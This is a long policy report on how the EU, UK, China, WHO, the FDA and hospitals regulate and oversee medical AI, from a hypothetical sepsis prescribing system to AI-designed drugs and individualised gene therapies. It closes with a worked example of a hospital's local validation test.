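Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a system under its own authority is a deployer. The deployer of version B is the hospital, and Article 26 sets out its duties. The hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. If it has reason to think the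 system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

"Authority" and "support" are the most useful words in Article 26's human-oversight requirement. A junior doctor who needs a consultant's permission to reject a drug the software recommends doesn't have authority over the software. Support should include enough staff on the shift that someone has time to read the chart before accepting the advice, though the article sets no staffing level.

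Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a system on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses helps to make decisions about them, but this duty doesn't extend to systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. The Act therefore wouldn't require a hospital to tell a patient that version B had suggested the antibiotic, although national rules on consent might.

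The Omnibus also softened the general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it, and now have to take measures to support its development. The separate training requirement for overseers of high-risk systems remains.

### Dates that apply to medical devices

The Omnibus, which the EU adopted on 8 July 2026 and published on 24 July, delayed the duties for high-risk systems. Systems on the separate list, such as hiring software, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products, including most AI-enabled medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028 (Arthur Cox, *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*), a year later than the original law required.

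Older products may stay outside the rules for longer. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the requirements will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes substantially after the relevant date, and that the regulation doesn't define "substantial". A company could therefore start selling a system in July 2028 and stay exempt by not redesigning it. This gives makers time to adjust, but it also encourages them to keep an old interface when a better one would help doctors notice mistakes.

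### The dispute over the device regulations

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to remove most AI Act duties from medical devices by moving the laws that govern them from Section A to Section B of an annex to the Act. Products under Section A laws must meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as their own rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products under Section B laws, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. The Commission could reintroduce individual requirements through secondary legislation, as Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains.

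The same dispute then arose over the Omnibus, a separate bill. On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted by a large majority to move devices to Section B, Medical Device Network reported. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted both sets of rules to keep applying, and a deal of 7 May kept devices in Section A, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. However, the Commission gained the power to limit individual AI Act duties for products whose own legislation already gives equivalent protection.

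The device bill is still pending, however. On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's public health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report, says that the committee supports removing requirements that appear in both laws and wants the Commission to write rules tailored to AI devices. The committee also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote in its session of 14–17 December, after which it would have to negotiate with the Council. For now, Articles 14 and 26 are set to apply to devices in 2028.

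Industry wants each product to go through a single assessment. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the trade association MedTech Europe argues for keeping human oversight and the other safeguards, but having specialised notified bodies check them as part of the ordinary device assessment. The AI Act does overlap with the device regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which already requires makers to reduce the risk of mistakes in use and to consider the training and experience of the intended users. A company that has to prove much the same thing in two formats may spend money on paperwork that it could have spent on testing.

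The Bundesärztekammer (2026), the German Medical Association, objects that some duties would disappear in the move, because device law has no concept of a deployer and so no provision for the hospital's duties. It also objects that requiring the Commission only to "take into account" the AI Act's requirements when writing device rules would permit weaker rules. It wants lawmakers to put the requirements into the device regulation itself, and wants no exemption to start before the replacement rules do.

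The treatment of machinery suggests that this worry is justified. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B and required the Commission to carry the high-risk requirements over into machinery law. The explainer *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the provisions to carry over, which include the design requirements, among them Article 14, but not Article 26.

Another critic, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned on the day of the committee's vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The warning may be right, but the association's members earn money from such checks.

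The industry argument is strong for Article 14 but weak for Article 26. A notified body can assess version B's override button under either law, provided both contain the full requirement. But it never inspects the hospital's night rota, so merging the two product assessments would not replace the hospital's duties. The hospital rules requested by the committee could fill that gap if they survive the negotiations.

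The Commission's bill would also delete the rule that makers must have financial cover for claims over defective devices. The Bundesärztekammer argues that weaker checks before sale call for stronger protection afterwards. It cites the scandal over PIP breast implants, in which compulsory insurance compensated French patients but did not cover victims abroad.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain left the EU before the AI Act was adopted and has no counterpart to Article 14. Its 2002 device regulations derive from older European directives that have no Rule 11, so manufacturers have been able to put much decision support software in class I and certify it themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has long planned to move such software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU device rules.

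The UK regulator, the MHRA, opened the AI Airlock, which it calls a regulatory sandbox, in 2024 to find out where the existing rules fail. Companies bring real products and work with the regulator, health service staff and other experts on a specific problem, such as how to show that a language model's answers are reliable enough. An early participant used a language model to answer clinicians' questions from national treatment guidelines. Companies in the programme must still follow device law, and taking part doesn't get a product approved.

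Version B would be a good candidate. The Airlock could run the planted-error test described above and publish the method, which might help other companies more than another statement of principles. The weakness is that the programme handles only a few products at a time.

In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare, led by the ophthalmologist Alastair Denniston, to advise it on a new framework. One of the commission's subjects is how to divide responsibility between makers, health organisations and clinicians, a question on which American doctors and technology companies disagree. Its recommendations do not bind anyone until ministers or the regulator act on them.

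### China

China restricts AI prescribing more directly. In 2022, its National Health Commission and traditional medicine administration issued rules for online medical care that require the treating doctor to issue each prescription personally and forbid the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically. The rules also bar AI software from impersonating a doctor or providing care in a doctor's place.

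These rules would clearly stop an online clinic from using version C. It is less clear whether they allow version B, in which the software chooses the drug and the doctor confirms it. A doctor who reads the chart and agrees has arguably issued the prescription personally, while one who approves two hundred prescriptions an hour has not done so in any useful sense, but their signatures would look the same. The rules also cover only online care, so they don't determine what a hospital ward may do.

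Product review is also strict. Guidance issued in 2021 by China's drug and device regulator puts AI software in the highest device class if it gives advice such as medication guidance or a treatment plan and its algorithm is not yet well established in medicine. Version B would almost certainly be in that class. China's separate ethics-review measures apply earlier, during development.

China's national plan of November 2025 nevertheless aims for nearly all primary care facilities to have AI assistance with diagnosis and treatment by 2030. Rural doctors with little specialist training may then have to check the software. They stand to gain the most from good advice but are also the least able to recognise when it is wrong.

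### World Health Organization guidance

Many countries have no agency that could examine version B. The World Health Organization (WHO) can't approve products for them, but in 2024 it published guidance on large multimodal models, which are general-purpose AI systems that handle text, images and other data. The WHO asks governments to assign an existing or new agency to assess and approve such systems for health care, as resources permit. It also recommends mandatory audits by independent third parties after release, when a system is used on a large scale.

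WHO's model framework for medical devices recommends that countries with almost no device regulation build it in stages. A government begins with basic controls, such as a legal definition of a device, a register of importers and products, and a way to report injuries. It adds its own technical reviews as it gains staff. In the meantime, it can use what WHO calls reliance, giving significant weight to another regulator's assessment while remaining responsible for the decision.

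Relying on a foreign review is sensible for a thermometer, which works the same way everywhere. It is riskier for version B, because local drug resistance may differ and the drug it recommends may be unavailable or more than the patient can afford. WHO's 2023 guidance on regulating AI for health stresses validation with data that represent the people who will receive care. A ministry with a small budget could accept the foreign review of the software's engineering and still require a few months of shadow testing in two or three local hospitals. Those hospitals would need a working laboratory to identify the microbes, and some of the hospitals most likely to want the software do not have one.

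## Drugs, gene therapies and individual treatments designed with AI

A regulator reviewing version B of the sepsis system is reviewing software. When AI designs a new drug or gene therapy, regulators mainly examine the product and its test results, and may never review the system that designed it.

For an ordinary drug, it makes sense to evaluate the product rather than how it was designed, because a tablet affects the liver in the same way whether a chemist or a program designed the molecule. Regulators never audited how chemists came up with their ideas either. This approach works less well when a system designs a different treatment for each patient, because no single product reaches enough people for a normal trial.

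### From the laboratory to the first dose

Before anyone tests an unapproved drug or biological product on people in the United States, the sponsor (the company or researcher responsible for the trial) must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. The main contents are:

- laboratory and animal studies showing what the drug does in the body and which organs it damages at high doses
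- manufacturing information, including the drug's composition, its impurities, and how long it stays stable
- a trial plan that says who can take part, what dose they will get, and when the researchers will stop

The animal studies help set the first human dose. In the FDA's usual method, the sponsor finds the highest dose that caused no noticeable harm in animals, converts it to a human equivalent based on body size, and divides by at least ten. If the highest harmless dose in rats was 50 mg per kilogram, dividing by the rat conversion factor of 6.2 gives about 8 mg per kilogram for a person. Dividing again by ten gives 0.8 mg per kilogram, or roughly 48 mg for someone who weighs 60 kg.

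As with a significant-risk device, the trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application if the agency doesn't object and a research ethics board approves the plan. Early trials usually start with a few people at the lowest dose and raise the dose in steps. The sponsor must tell the FDA within seven days if the drug may have caused an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, and within fifteen days if it may have caused any other serious, unexpected reaction.

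The sponsor has to give a reason for studying the drug but doesn't have to hand over or validate the software that proposed it.

### Rentosertib

The best-known AI-designed drug, rentosertib, has gone through this ordinary sequence. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Software from Insilico Medicine picked out the enzyme TNIK as a target and then generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for further testing. The paper also describes tests of the drug in animals and then in a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy people.

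Zuojun Xu and colleagues published the phase 2a trial in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting what. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the safety results:

| Daily treatment | Patients | Patients with any adverse event | Patients with a serious adverse event |
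|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

The researchers measured lung function by forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group.

That difference is promising for a disease that normally only gets worse, but the groups were tiny. The 95% confidence interval ran from a gain of 10.9 ml to a gain of 185.9 ml in the 60 mg group, and from a loss of 116.1 ml to a gain of 75.6 ml in the placebo group. A rough calculation from these intervals gives a difference of about 119 ml, give or take 130 ml, so chance could still explain it.

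The group with the best lung results also had the highest rate of serious adverse events, at 39% (7 of 18 patients) compared with 18% on placebo. This too could be chance, and the drug doesn't necessarily cause every serious event during a trial. Still, the difference seems at odds with PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), an announcement from the lead investigator's hospital, which reports that the trial found no serious safety issues. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common adverse events that made patients stop treatment.

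Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had taken rentosertib in a larger, phase 3 trial, which should enrol 320 people at 47 centres in China. Participants will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and the main measure is how fast their lung capacity declines. No regulator has approved the drug. Xu expects approval to take three or four years from the start of phase 3, if all goes well.

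AI may have shortened the search for a drug molecule, but it hasn't removed the slow process of clinical trials, and there is little reason to think it should. According to AJMC, AI-discovered drugs have generally failed in phase 2 trials about as often as other drugs.

### When regulators examine the model

The FDA does take an interest in a model when a sponsor uses its output as evidence. If a company replaces an animal study with a model's prediction of toxicity, for example, that prediction becomes part of the case for the drug's safety, and an error could hurt someone.

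The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps for judging whether a model is credible for a particular use:

1. Define the question the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence will go into the answer.
3. Assess the model risk. This combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of deciding wrongly.
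4. Write a plan for establishing credibility, covering the model, its training data and how the sponsor will test it.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the use.

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with a hypothetical drug, Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, all participants stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model alone would decide, so its influence is high. A mistake could leave someone having the reaction far from help, so the consequence is also high. Together, these make the model risk high.

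Suppose 20 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction and the model correctly flags 90% of them. The other two would go home and have the reaction there.

In the agency's second example, a model uses photographs to check whether vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug. A badly filled vial could cause a dosing mistake, so the consequence is again high. But the factory also measures a sample from every batch by other means, which reduces the model's influence and lowers the risk to medium.

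The FDA may ask for more information when the risk is higher. It wants confidence intervals for every performance measure and test data that are independent of the training data. If a person will work with the model, the sponsor should test the two together.

A sponsor whose model falls short can improve the model or its testing, add safeguards, change the modelling approach, or bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model. The sponsor can also revise or drop the proposed use. Adding evidence is sensible, though it means a mediocre model can stay in an application as long as little depends on it.

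The FDA's web page still listed the framework as a draft in March 2026, more than a year after publication, and even a final version would only contain recommendations. The framework would apply to a model that decided which rentosertib patients could skip liver tests, but it excludes drug discovery, including Insilico's choice of TNIK and its design of the molecule.

In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles for AI in drug development. They call for a clear context of use, testing in proportion to risk, good data records, monitoring over a model's lifetime, human-centred design, and teams with several kinds of expertise. A company working in both markets can plan around one set of expectations, but the principles are too general for it to determine whether a given model passes.

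### Software supplied with a drug

Drug regulators also oversee apps that companies distribute for use with approved drugs. The FDA's policy, finalised on 20 October 2026, treats what such an app shows a patient, caregiver or clinician as part of the drug's labelling. According to Legal 500's *FDA Finalizes Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-related Software* (2026), the policy covers software that a drug's sponsor distributes, directly or through a partner, if the output supplements or explains the drug. It generally excludes content that is only about a disease.

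The FDA reviews and approves required labelling, such as the official prescribing information, while companies write promotional labelling themselves and send it to the agency when they first use it. An app's output generally becomes required labelling if the drug can't be used safely and effectively without the app, or if good studies show that the app meaningfully improves a clinical outcome. Otherwise it is promotional. The prescribing information should still briefly describe an app that relies on data from a device, such as an inhaler with a sensor.

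If an antibiotic's manufacturer gave hospitals a calculator for dosing its drug, the calculator's output would be labelling under the FDA's guidance on prescription drug use-related software. The guidance wouldn't apply to a similar calculator sold by a company with no connection to the manufacturer. Either calculator might also be a medical device, but the guidance doesn't address that question. Pollard, Mikson and colleagues (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-Related Software*, add that where software works with a drug-device combination, the manufacturer should explain why it doesn't expect the software to cause errors such as wrong doses.

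A side effect of the policy is that some companies will presumably choose not to study whether their apps help patients. A company that proves its app helps can say so in the prescribing information, but the FDA then has to approve certain later changes to the app's content. Companies that never run the study have more freedom to update their apps.

### Treatments designed for one patient

Rentosertib is the same molecule for everyone in the trial. In some newer treatments, the sponsor sets one method, which produces a different product for each patient.

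Personalised cancer vaccines are the most developed example of individual treatments designed with AI. Doctors take a sample of the tumour, and a laboratory compares its genes with those of the patient's healthy cells. An algorithm then ranks the mutations by how likely the resulting abnormal proteins are to provoke an immune attack. The manufacturer puts instructions for the top candidates into a strand of messenger RNA. The vaccine that Moderna and Merck are developing can include up to 34 candidates. Because each vaccine is designed for one patient, it cannot be tested on other people first.

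Researchers can still run a randomized trial of the method. Jeffrey Weber and colleagues reported one in *The Lancet* in 2024, with 157 people who had had surgery for melanoma. All received the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab, and 107 also received a vaccine. After 18 months, 79% of the vaccine group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 62% of the others, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The companies have since started larger trials.

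A trial like this tests the algorithm, the factory and the vaccine together. Patients need to know how the combination performs, but the trial doesn't show whether the algorithm chose targets well. A simpler ranking might have done equally well, or a better one might have saved more people. If the company retrains the algorithm afterwards, the trial supports the new version only to the extent that it picks similar targets.

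The FDA's credibility framework covers manufacturing but excludes drug discovery, and that exclusion is hard to apply here. Choosing the targets resembles discovery, but the software repeats it for every patient after the trial has begun, which makes it more like a manufacturing step. It therefore seems better to treat it as covered by the framework.

Gene editing has been used to treat a single child, KJ Muldoon, who was born with CPS1 deficiency, a rare disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood and can damage the brain. In about six months, doctors and scientists in Philadelphia and elsewhere built a gene editor to correct one of his mutations. He received the first of three doses in February 2025, under an investigational new drug (IND) application for one patient. He could then eat more protein and take less medication, though his doctors needed longer to judge the full effect.

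His team found the editor largely by screening candidates in cells, so the therapy was not AI-designed in the way rentosertib was. But the team had to search many possible editors for one that would correct the mutation without altering the rest of the genome, and software can take over more and more of that search.

### The plausible mechanism approach

KJ's case left the FDA with a practical problem, because hundreds of mutations can cause the same disease and companies won't run a separate trial for each mutation that only a handful of people have. Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA's centre for biological products, joked in 2024 that the agency couldn't handle "three billion visits" a year, one for every letter of the genome, according to BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy*.

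Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, then senior FDA officials, proposed an answer in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2025, using KJ as their example. The agency followed with draft guidance in February 2026. Under the "plausible mechanism" framework, a sponsor relies on five kinds of evidence:

- a specific genetic or molecular fault that clearly causes the disease
- a therapy aimed directly at that fault or its immediate biological effect
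- good records of how the disease progresses without treatment
- confirmation that the therapy reached and changed its target
- an improvement in patients' health or in the course of the disease

The plausible mechanism pathway requires more than a good theory, despite its name. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* (2026) stresses that the FDA has not created a new route to approval and that sponsors must still meet the existing legal standards. Tracy Beth Høeg, then the acting head of the agency's drug centre, said the same at the launch, according to RAPS's *FDA proposes plausible mechanism pathway*.

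A few patients can be strong evidence that a treatment works if the disease is predictable. In a hypothetical trial, a gene-editing method is used on eight children, each with a different mutation in the same gene. Records show that only one in ten untreated children stays stable for a year. If five of the eight treated children are stable after a year, chance alone would produce a result at least that good in about one in 2,300 such trials.

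The calculation depends heavily on the records, because the treated children may have been healthier to begin with, or had better nursing, than children who fell ill a decade ago. This is why the list includes the natural history of the disease.

Eight patients provide much less evidence about safety. Even if none of them had a serious reaction, the true rate of serious reactions could be as high as about 31%. Some of the risk also changes from child to child. In a typical design, the particle that carries the editor into the liver and the enzyme that makes the edit stay the same, so experience with them accumulates. The guide, a short piece of RNA that leads the enzyme to the mutation, is different each time, and a new guide can lead the enzyme to a wrong place that no earlier guide led it to.

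On 27 October 2026 the FDA issued another draft, on how one licence could cover many such variants. The sponsor would propose an "individualized feature space", meaning limits within which the editing components may vary. Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) says that in most cases a sponsor could add a new variant inside those limits based on laboratory tests, without another clinical study. The sponsor would need clinical data if the laboratory results didn't reliably predict what happens in patients. The draft covers only diseases caused by known faults in a single gene, and every variant must be intended to achieve the same editing result.

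In the example, the method would be approved based on results from the first eight children. A ninth child with a different mutation could then get a new guide once that guide had passed predefined tests in cells.

Under a separate draft on genome editing, sponsors can also save work earlier by referring to data in previous INDs, with permission if another company owns them. AGG's *You Can’t Call It Cheatin’* notes that sponsors have less flexibility at the licensing stage, when the FDA expects applicants to submit the manufacturing information themselves and control the process directly.

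These policies are not settled. The FDA's page still marked the February guidance as a draft in June 2026, and comments on the October draft closed on 27 November. Legal 500's *FDA Signals A "Fit-for-Purpose" Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026) reports that company executives at a rare-disease meeting that autumn wanted to see the promised flexibility in actual decisions, and that several leaders asked for a framework that would outlast the current administration.

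None of this requires a review of design software. The limits in the October draft apply to the editing components, so a company could presumably replace the program that chooses its guides without breaching its licence, as long as each new guide passed the tests.

### Biosafety committees and the end of national review

Many gene-therapy trials also need approval from an institutional biosafety committee. NIH guidelines require this at institutions that receive NIH support for research with engineered genetic material. A committee has at least five members, two of whom must come from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

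An ethics board concentrates on the people in the trial, and a biosafety committee also considers the people around them. For a therapy carried by a modified virus, the committee would ask whether patients could shed the virus at home, what a nurse should do after a needle injury, and how the hospital will dispose of the waste. It has no particular reason to ask how software chose the gene sequence, and it doesn't review conventional small molecules such as rentosertib.

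Treatments like KJ's are also exempt from biosafety committee approval, because since 2019 the NIH guidelines have not counted treatment under a single-patient IND as research. The exemption prevents delay for a dying child, but it also means that the most unusual products can get less local review than others.

There was also a national body until 2019, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which NIH set up in 1974. It later discussed proposed gene-therapy trials in public, including the first ones around 1990. After Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene-therapy trial in 1999, the committee was one of the places where scientists and the public could hear what had gone wrong.

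By the 2010s the field had grown and the FDA was reviewing the same trials. An Institute of Medicine panel advised NIH to keep the national committee only for exceptional cases. In 2019 NIH went further and ended national review of individual trials, along with the requirement to register them with NIH and report their adverse events there. It also renamed the committee and broadened its role to advising on emerging technologies.

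Most of what ended was duplication, but the loss of public discussion matters. The FDA keeps INDs confidential and usually consults outside advisers in public only when a product is close to approval. Since June 2025 NIH has required institutions to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees, which helps a little, but minutes from one hospital can't replace national experts comparing several similar proposals. If three companies adopted the same flawed method for choosing gene-editing guides, the FDA might notice, but nobody outside the agency would be well placed to.

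### Whether independent experts should review the designing system

There is a strong case against reviewing the AI software used to design ordinary drugs. Trials can find harm whatever its source, and expert approval of the software would not make a drug safer. Approval might even do damage by giving doctors confidence that the clinical data don't justify. Companies would also have to reveal valuable methods, and the software would probably have changed by the time a panel finished its review.

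Success with one drug isn't much evidence about the software either. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, which grades evidence from benchmark tests up to laboratory experiments, treats rentosertib's progress as support for the approach behind it. It does offer some support, but judging the approach also requires knowing how many of its other proposals failed, and a company has little reason to publicize those.

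For individual treatments, the argument depends on whether anyone can check the product before the patient gets it. A laboratory can put a gene-editing guide into cells with the patient's mutation and measure how often the edit succeeds. It can also look for edits in the wrong places, though it may miss rare ones. If the software suggests a poor guide, these tests have a good chance of catching it.

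When an algorithm chooses the sequences for a cancer vaccine, a laboratory can confirm that the vaccine contains them, but it has no quick and reliable way to tell whether they are the right ones. A poor choice would probably make the vaccine weak rather than toxic, and if the cancer came back, nobody could tell whether better sequences would have prevented it.

Errors of this kind could also be concentrated in certain groups. These algorithms predict which protein fragments a patient's cells will display, which depends on inherited tissue types. There is less training data for some types that are common outside Europe. If the algorithm worked badly for one patient in twenty, about five of the 107 vaccinated people in the melanoma trial would have been affected, far too few to be noticeable in the overall result. An outside expert with access to the software could directly test how well it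 works for that group.

The best objection to expert review is that it could delay treatment. A child with CPS1 deficiency can suffer brain damage in days, so a committee that meets once a month would be too slow to help. But experts could review a method once before its first use, and again only after a substantial change, leaving laboratory tests and doctors to check each patient's product. For example, a company could run a new version on a few hundred stored tumour samples and call the experts back if the targets differed noticeably from the previous version's.

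FDA reviewers could do this work, and they already see confidential data. Outsiders would be more useful for comparing methods across companies and publishing what they learned, roughly as the old national committee did for gene therapy. Independent review seems worthwhile for vaccine-style systems, where neither a trial nor a laboratory test can isolate the software's mistakes. For gene editing, stricter tests of each guide would probably protect patients more. For drugs like rentosertib, the experts' time is better spent on the trial results.

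## Approval and monitoring inside a hospital

A hospital can test version B of the sepsis system on its own patients before any doctor relies on it, whereas outside experts may never see the software that designed a drug. In the United States, hospitals are largely free to decide whether to run such a test.

### A procedure for approving version B

A careful hospital could take eight steps:

1. It lists every system that influences treatment, with the software version and the wards that use it. The list should include features that arrive in a routine update of the patient record system.
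2. It names one senior clinician who is responsible for version B and can suspend it without asking anyone.
3. It sets up a review committee that doesn't answer to the department buying the product.
4. The committee examines the maker's evidence, especially which patients the maker tested the software on and where it failed.
5. The hospital runs a shadow test on its own patients.
6. The committee decides which wards may use version B, and for which patients.
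7. The responsible clinician monitors the results after launch.
8. The hospital decides in advance which results would make it switch the software off, and who would then choose the antibiotics.

The committee needs to be independent because an emergency department chief who has spent a year arguing for version B will find it hard to judge a disappointing test fairly. The chief should tell the committee what the department needs, but shouldn't vote. Complete independence is unrealistic, since the people at a hospital who know most about sepsis are often the ones who want the tool.

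US federal law doesn't require any of these steps by name, but some general duties overlap with them. Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must run a quality improvement programme, which could cover software. A federal nondiscrimination rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Hospitals must also report some injuries involving medical devices, and patients can sue hospitals for negligence. EU law is due to require several of these steps for high-risk medical AI from August 2028.

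### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, has published voluntary guidance on approving and monitoring AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance, announced on 17 September 2025 (CHAI, 2025), covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. HAP's *5 Fast Facts* (2025), a summary by Pennsylvania's hospital association, says hospitals should create formal governance teams that include people with AI expertise. According to the trade magazine 24x7, hospitals should also have policies on local validation.

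In June 2026 the Joint Commission began offering a certification based on the guidance, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). CHAI had just released playbooks to help hospitals apply the guidance, on topics including oversight committees, risk assessments and vendor supervision. The certification is also voluntary, and the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) stresses that it assesses the organisation, not individual AI products.

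It makes sense to certify organisations, because a product that works in one hospital may fail in another. But a certified hospital could still make a bad decision about a particular version of the software. A patient who sees the certificate might also assume that somebody outside the hospital had checked the software. The hospitals that apply will probably be those that already have a working committee.

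### What vendors must disclose

Federal rules are about to give hospitals less help in getting the maker's evidence for a committee to examine. The rules come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for patient record systems. Hospitals need certified systems to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

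Since January 2025, certified record systems that offer a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, have had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". These include who built and funded the tool, the intended patients, known risks, training data, test results and maintenance plans (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Developers have also had to apply risk management to the tools. ONC has proposed dropping the disclosures, which the California Attorney General (2026) compared to a nutrition label in a letter about the proposal.

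ONC published its HTI-5 final rule on 28 October 2026. The rule ends both the disclosure duty and the risk-management duty on 28 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Vendors may still publish the information, and contracts may require them to.

ONC's main reason was that clinicians seldom opened the disclosures while treating patients. It also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. Two years earlier, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had encouraged clinicians to tell their leaders and vendors to "show me the source attributes!"

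The first argument should be about purchasing committees, which have time to study a model's training data, rather than doctors on a night shift, who don't. Some of the public comments on the proposal made this point. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the disclosures. ONC's reference to the FDA doesn't help with software that the FDA never reviews, such as the sepsis company's discharge tool.

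The US health department estimates that the whole rule, which also removes many requirements unrelated to AI, will save $1.55 billion. ONC expects developers to invest their savings instead of lowering prices, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Hospitals will have to request the information themselves, so part of the saving is a cost shifted to them. A large hospital chain can refuse to sign a contract without the 31 attributes, but a rural hospital with 25 beds has little bargaining power.

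Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the attributes in the purchase contract and with every model update. A contract for version B should also give the hospital access to the software's logs and the right to stop using the product without penalty. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, though Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) says it is unclear whether the rule would include new disclosure requirements.

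### A local test of the sepsis system

Even from complete disclosure, a hospital can't learn how often version B will be right on its own wards. Suppose a hospital runs a shadow test on 1,000 emergency patients and 1,000 patients on general wards, all with signs of a possible infection. For each patient, version B proposes either an antibiotic or nothing. Two specialists who haven't seen the output later read the charts and decide who had sepsis. All figures here are invented.

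The software has a sensitivity of 80% in both the emergency department and the wards, meaning it proposes treatment for 80% of patients with sepsis. Its specificity is 90% in both, meaning it proposes nothing for 90% of patients without sepsis. But 10% of emergency patients have sepsis, compared with 2% of ward patients.

| Result | Emergency department | General wards |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
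| Proposals for patients with sepsis | 100 × 0.80 = 80 | 20 × 0.80 = 16 |
| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 980 |
| Proposals for patients without sepsis | 900 × 0.10 = 90 | 980 × 0.10 = 98 |
| All proposals | 170 | 114 |
| Share of proposals that are right | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% |
| Patients with sepsis and no proposal | 20 | 4 |

The software has the same sensitivity and specificity in both places, but its proposals are right less often on the wards because so few patients there have sepsis. A 10% error rate among the 980 patients without sepsis produces 98 wrong proposals, far more than the number of sepsis cases. A maker that accurately reported only sensitivity and specificity could therefore mislead a committee.

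"Right" here means only that the patient has sepsis. If the software chose a suitable drug for nine in ten of those patients, both the diagnosis and the drug would be right in 42% of its emergency department proposals and about 13% of its ward proposals.

The committee should not switch on version B in the general wards. Doctors there would see about six unnecessary proposals for every correct one, and after rejecting those six they might well reject the correct one too. For 47% of its proposals to be correct, as in the emergency department, the software would need a specificity of about 98% at the same sensitivity. The company could adjust it to make fewer proposals, but it would then probably miss more patients with sepsis.

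For the emergency department, the committee should compare version B with the doctors who treated the same patients. Suppose 100 patients had sepsis. The doctors treated 85 of them, missed 15, and treated another 115 patients unnecessarily. The software would have missed 20 and treated 90 unnecessarily. This isn't a good enough record for the software to replace the doctors' judgment. But if it had flagged 10 of the 15 patients the doctors missed, doctors using it as a second opinion might have found up to 95 of the 100.

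That would justify a trial of perhaps three months in the emergency department, for adults only and with one fixed version of the software. Approval should lapse at the end unless the committee renews it. Otherwise the software could stay in use for years because nobody had put it back on the agenda.

The committee should also check whether the software works equally well for different groups. Suppose 30 of the 100 emergency patients with sepsis needed an interpreter, and version B proposed treatment for 20 of them (67%), compared with 60 of the other 70 (86%). The gap could be due to chance, or doctors may write shorter notes when they work through an interpreter, giving the software less information. The committee should find the cause before launch, or exclude these patients from the trial and tell the doctors why.

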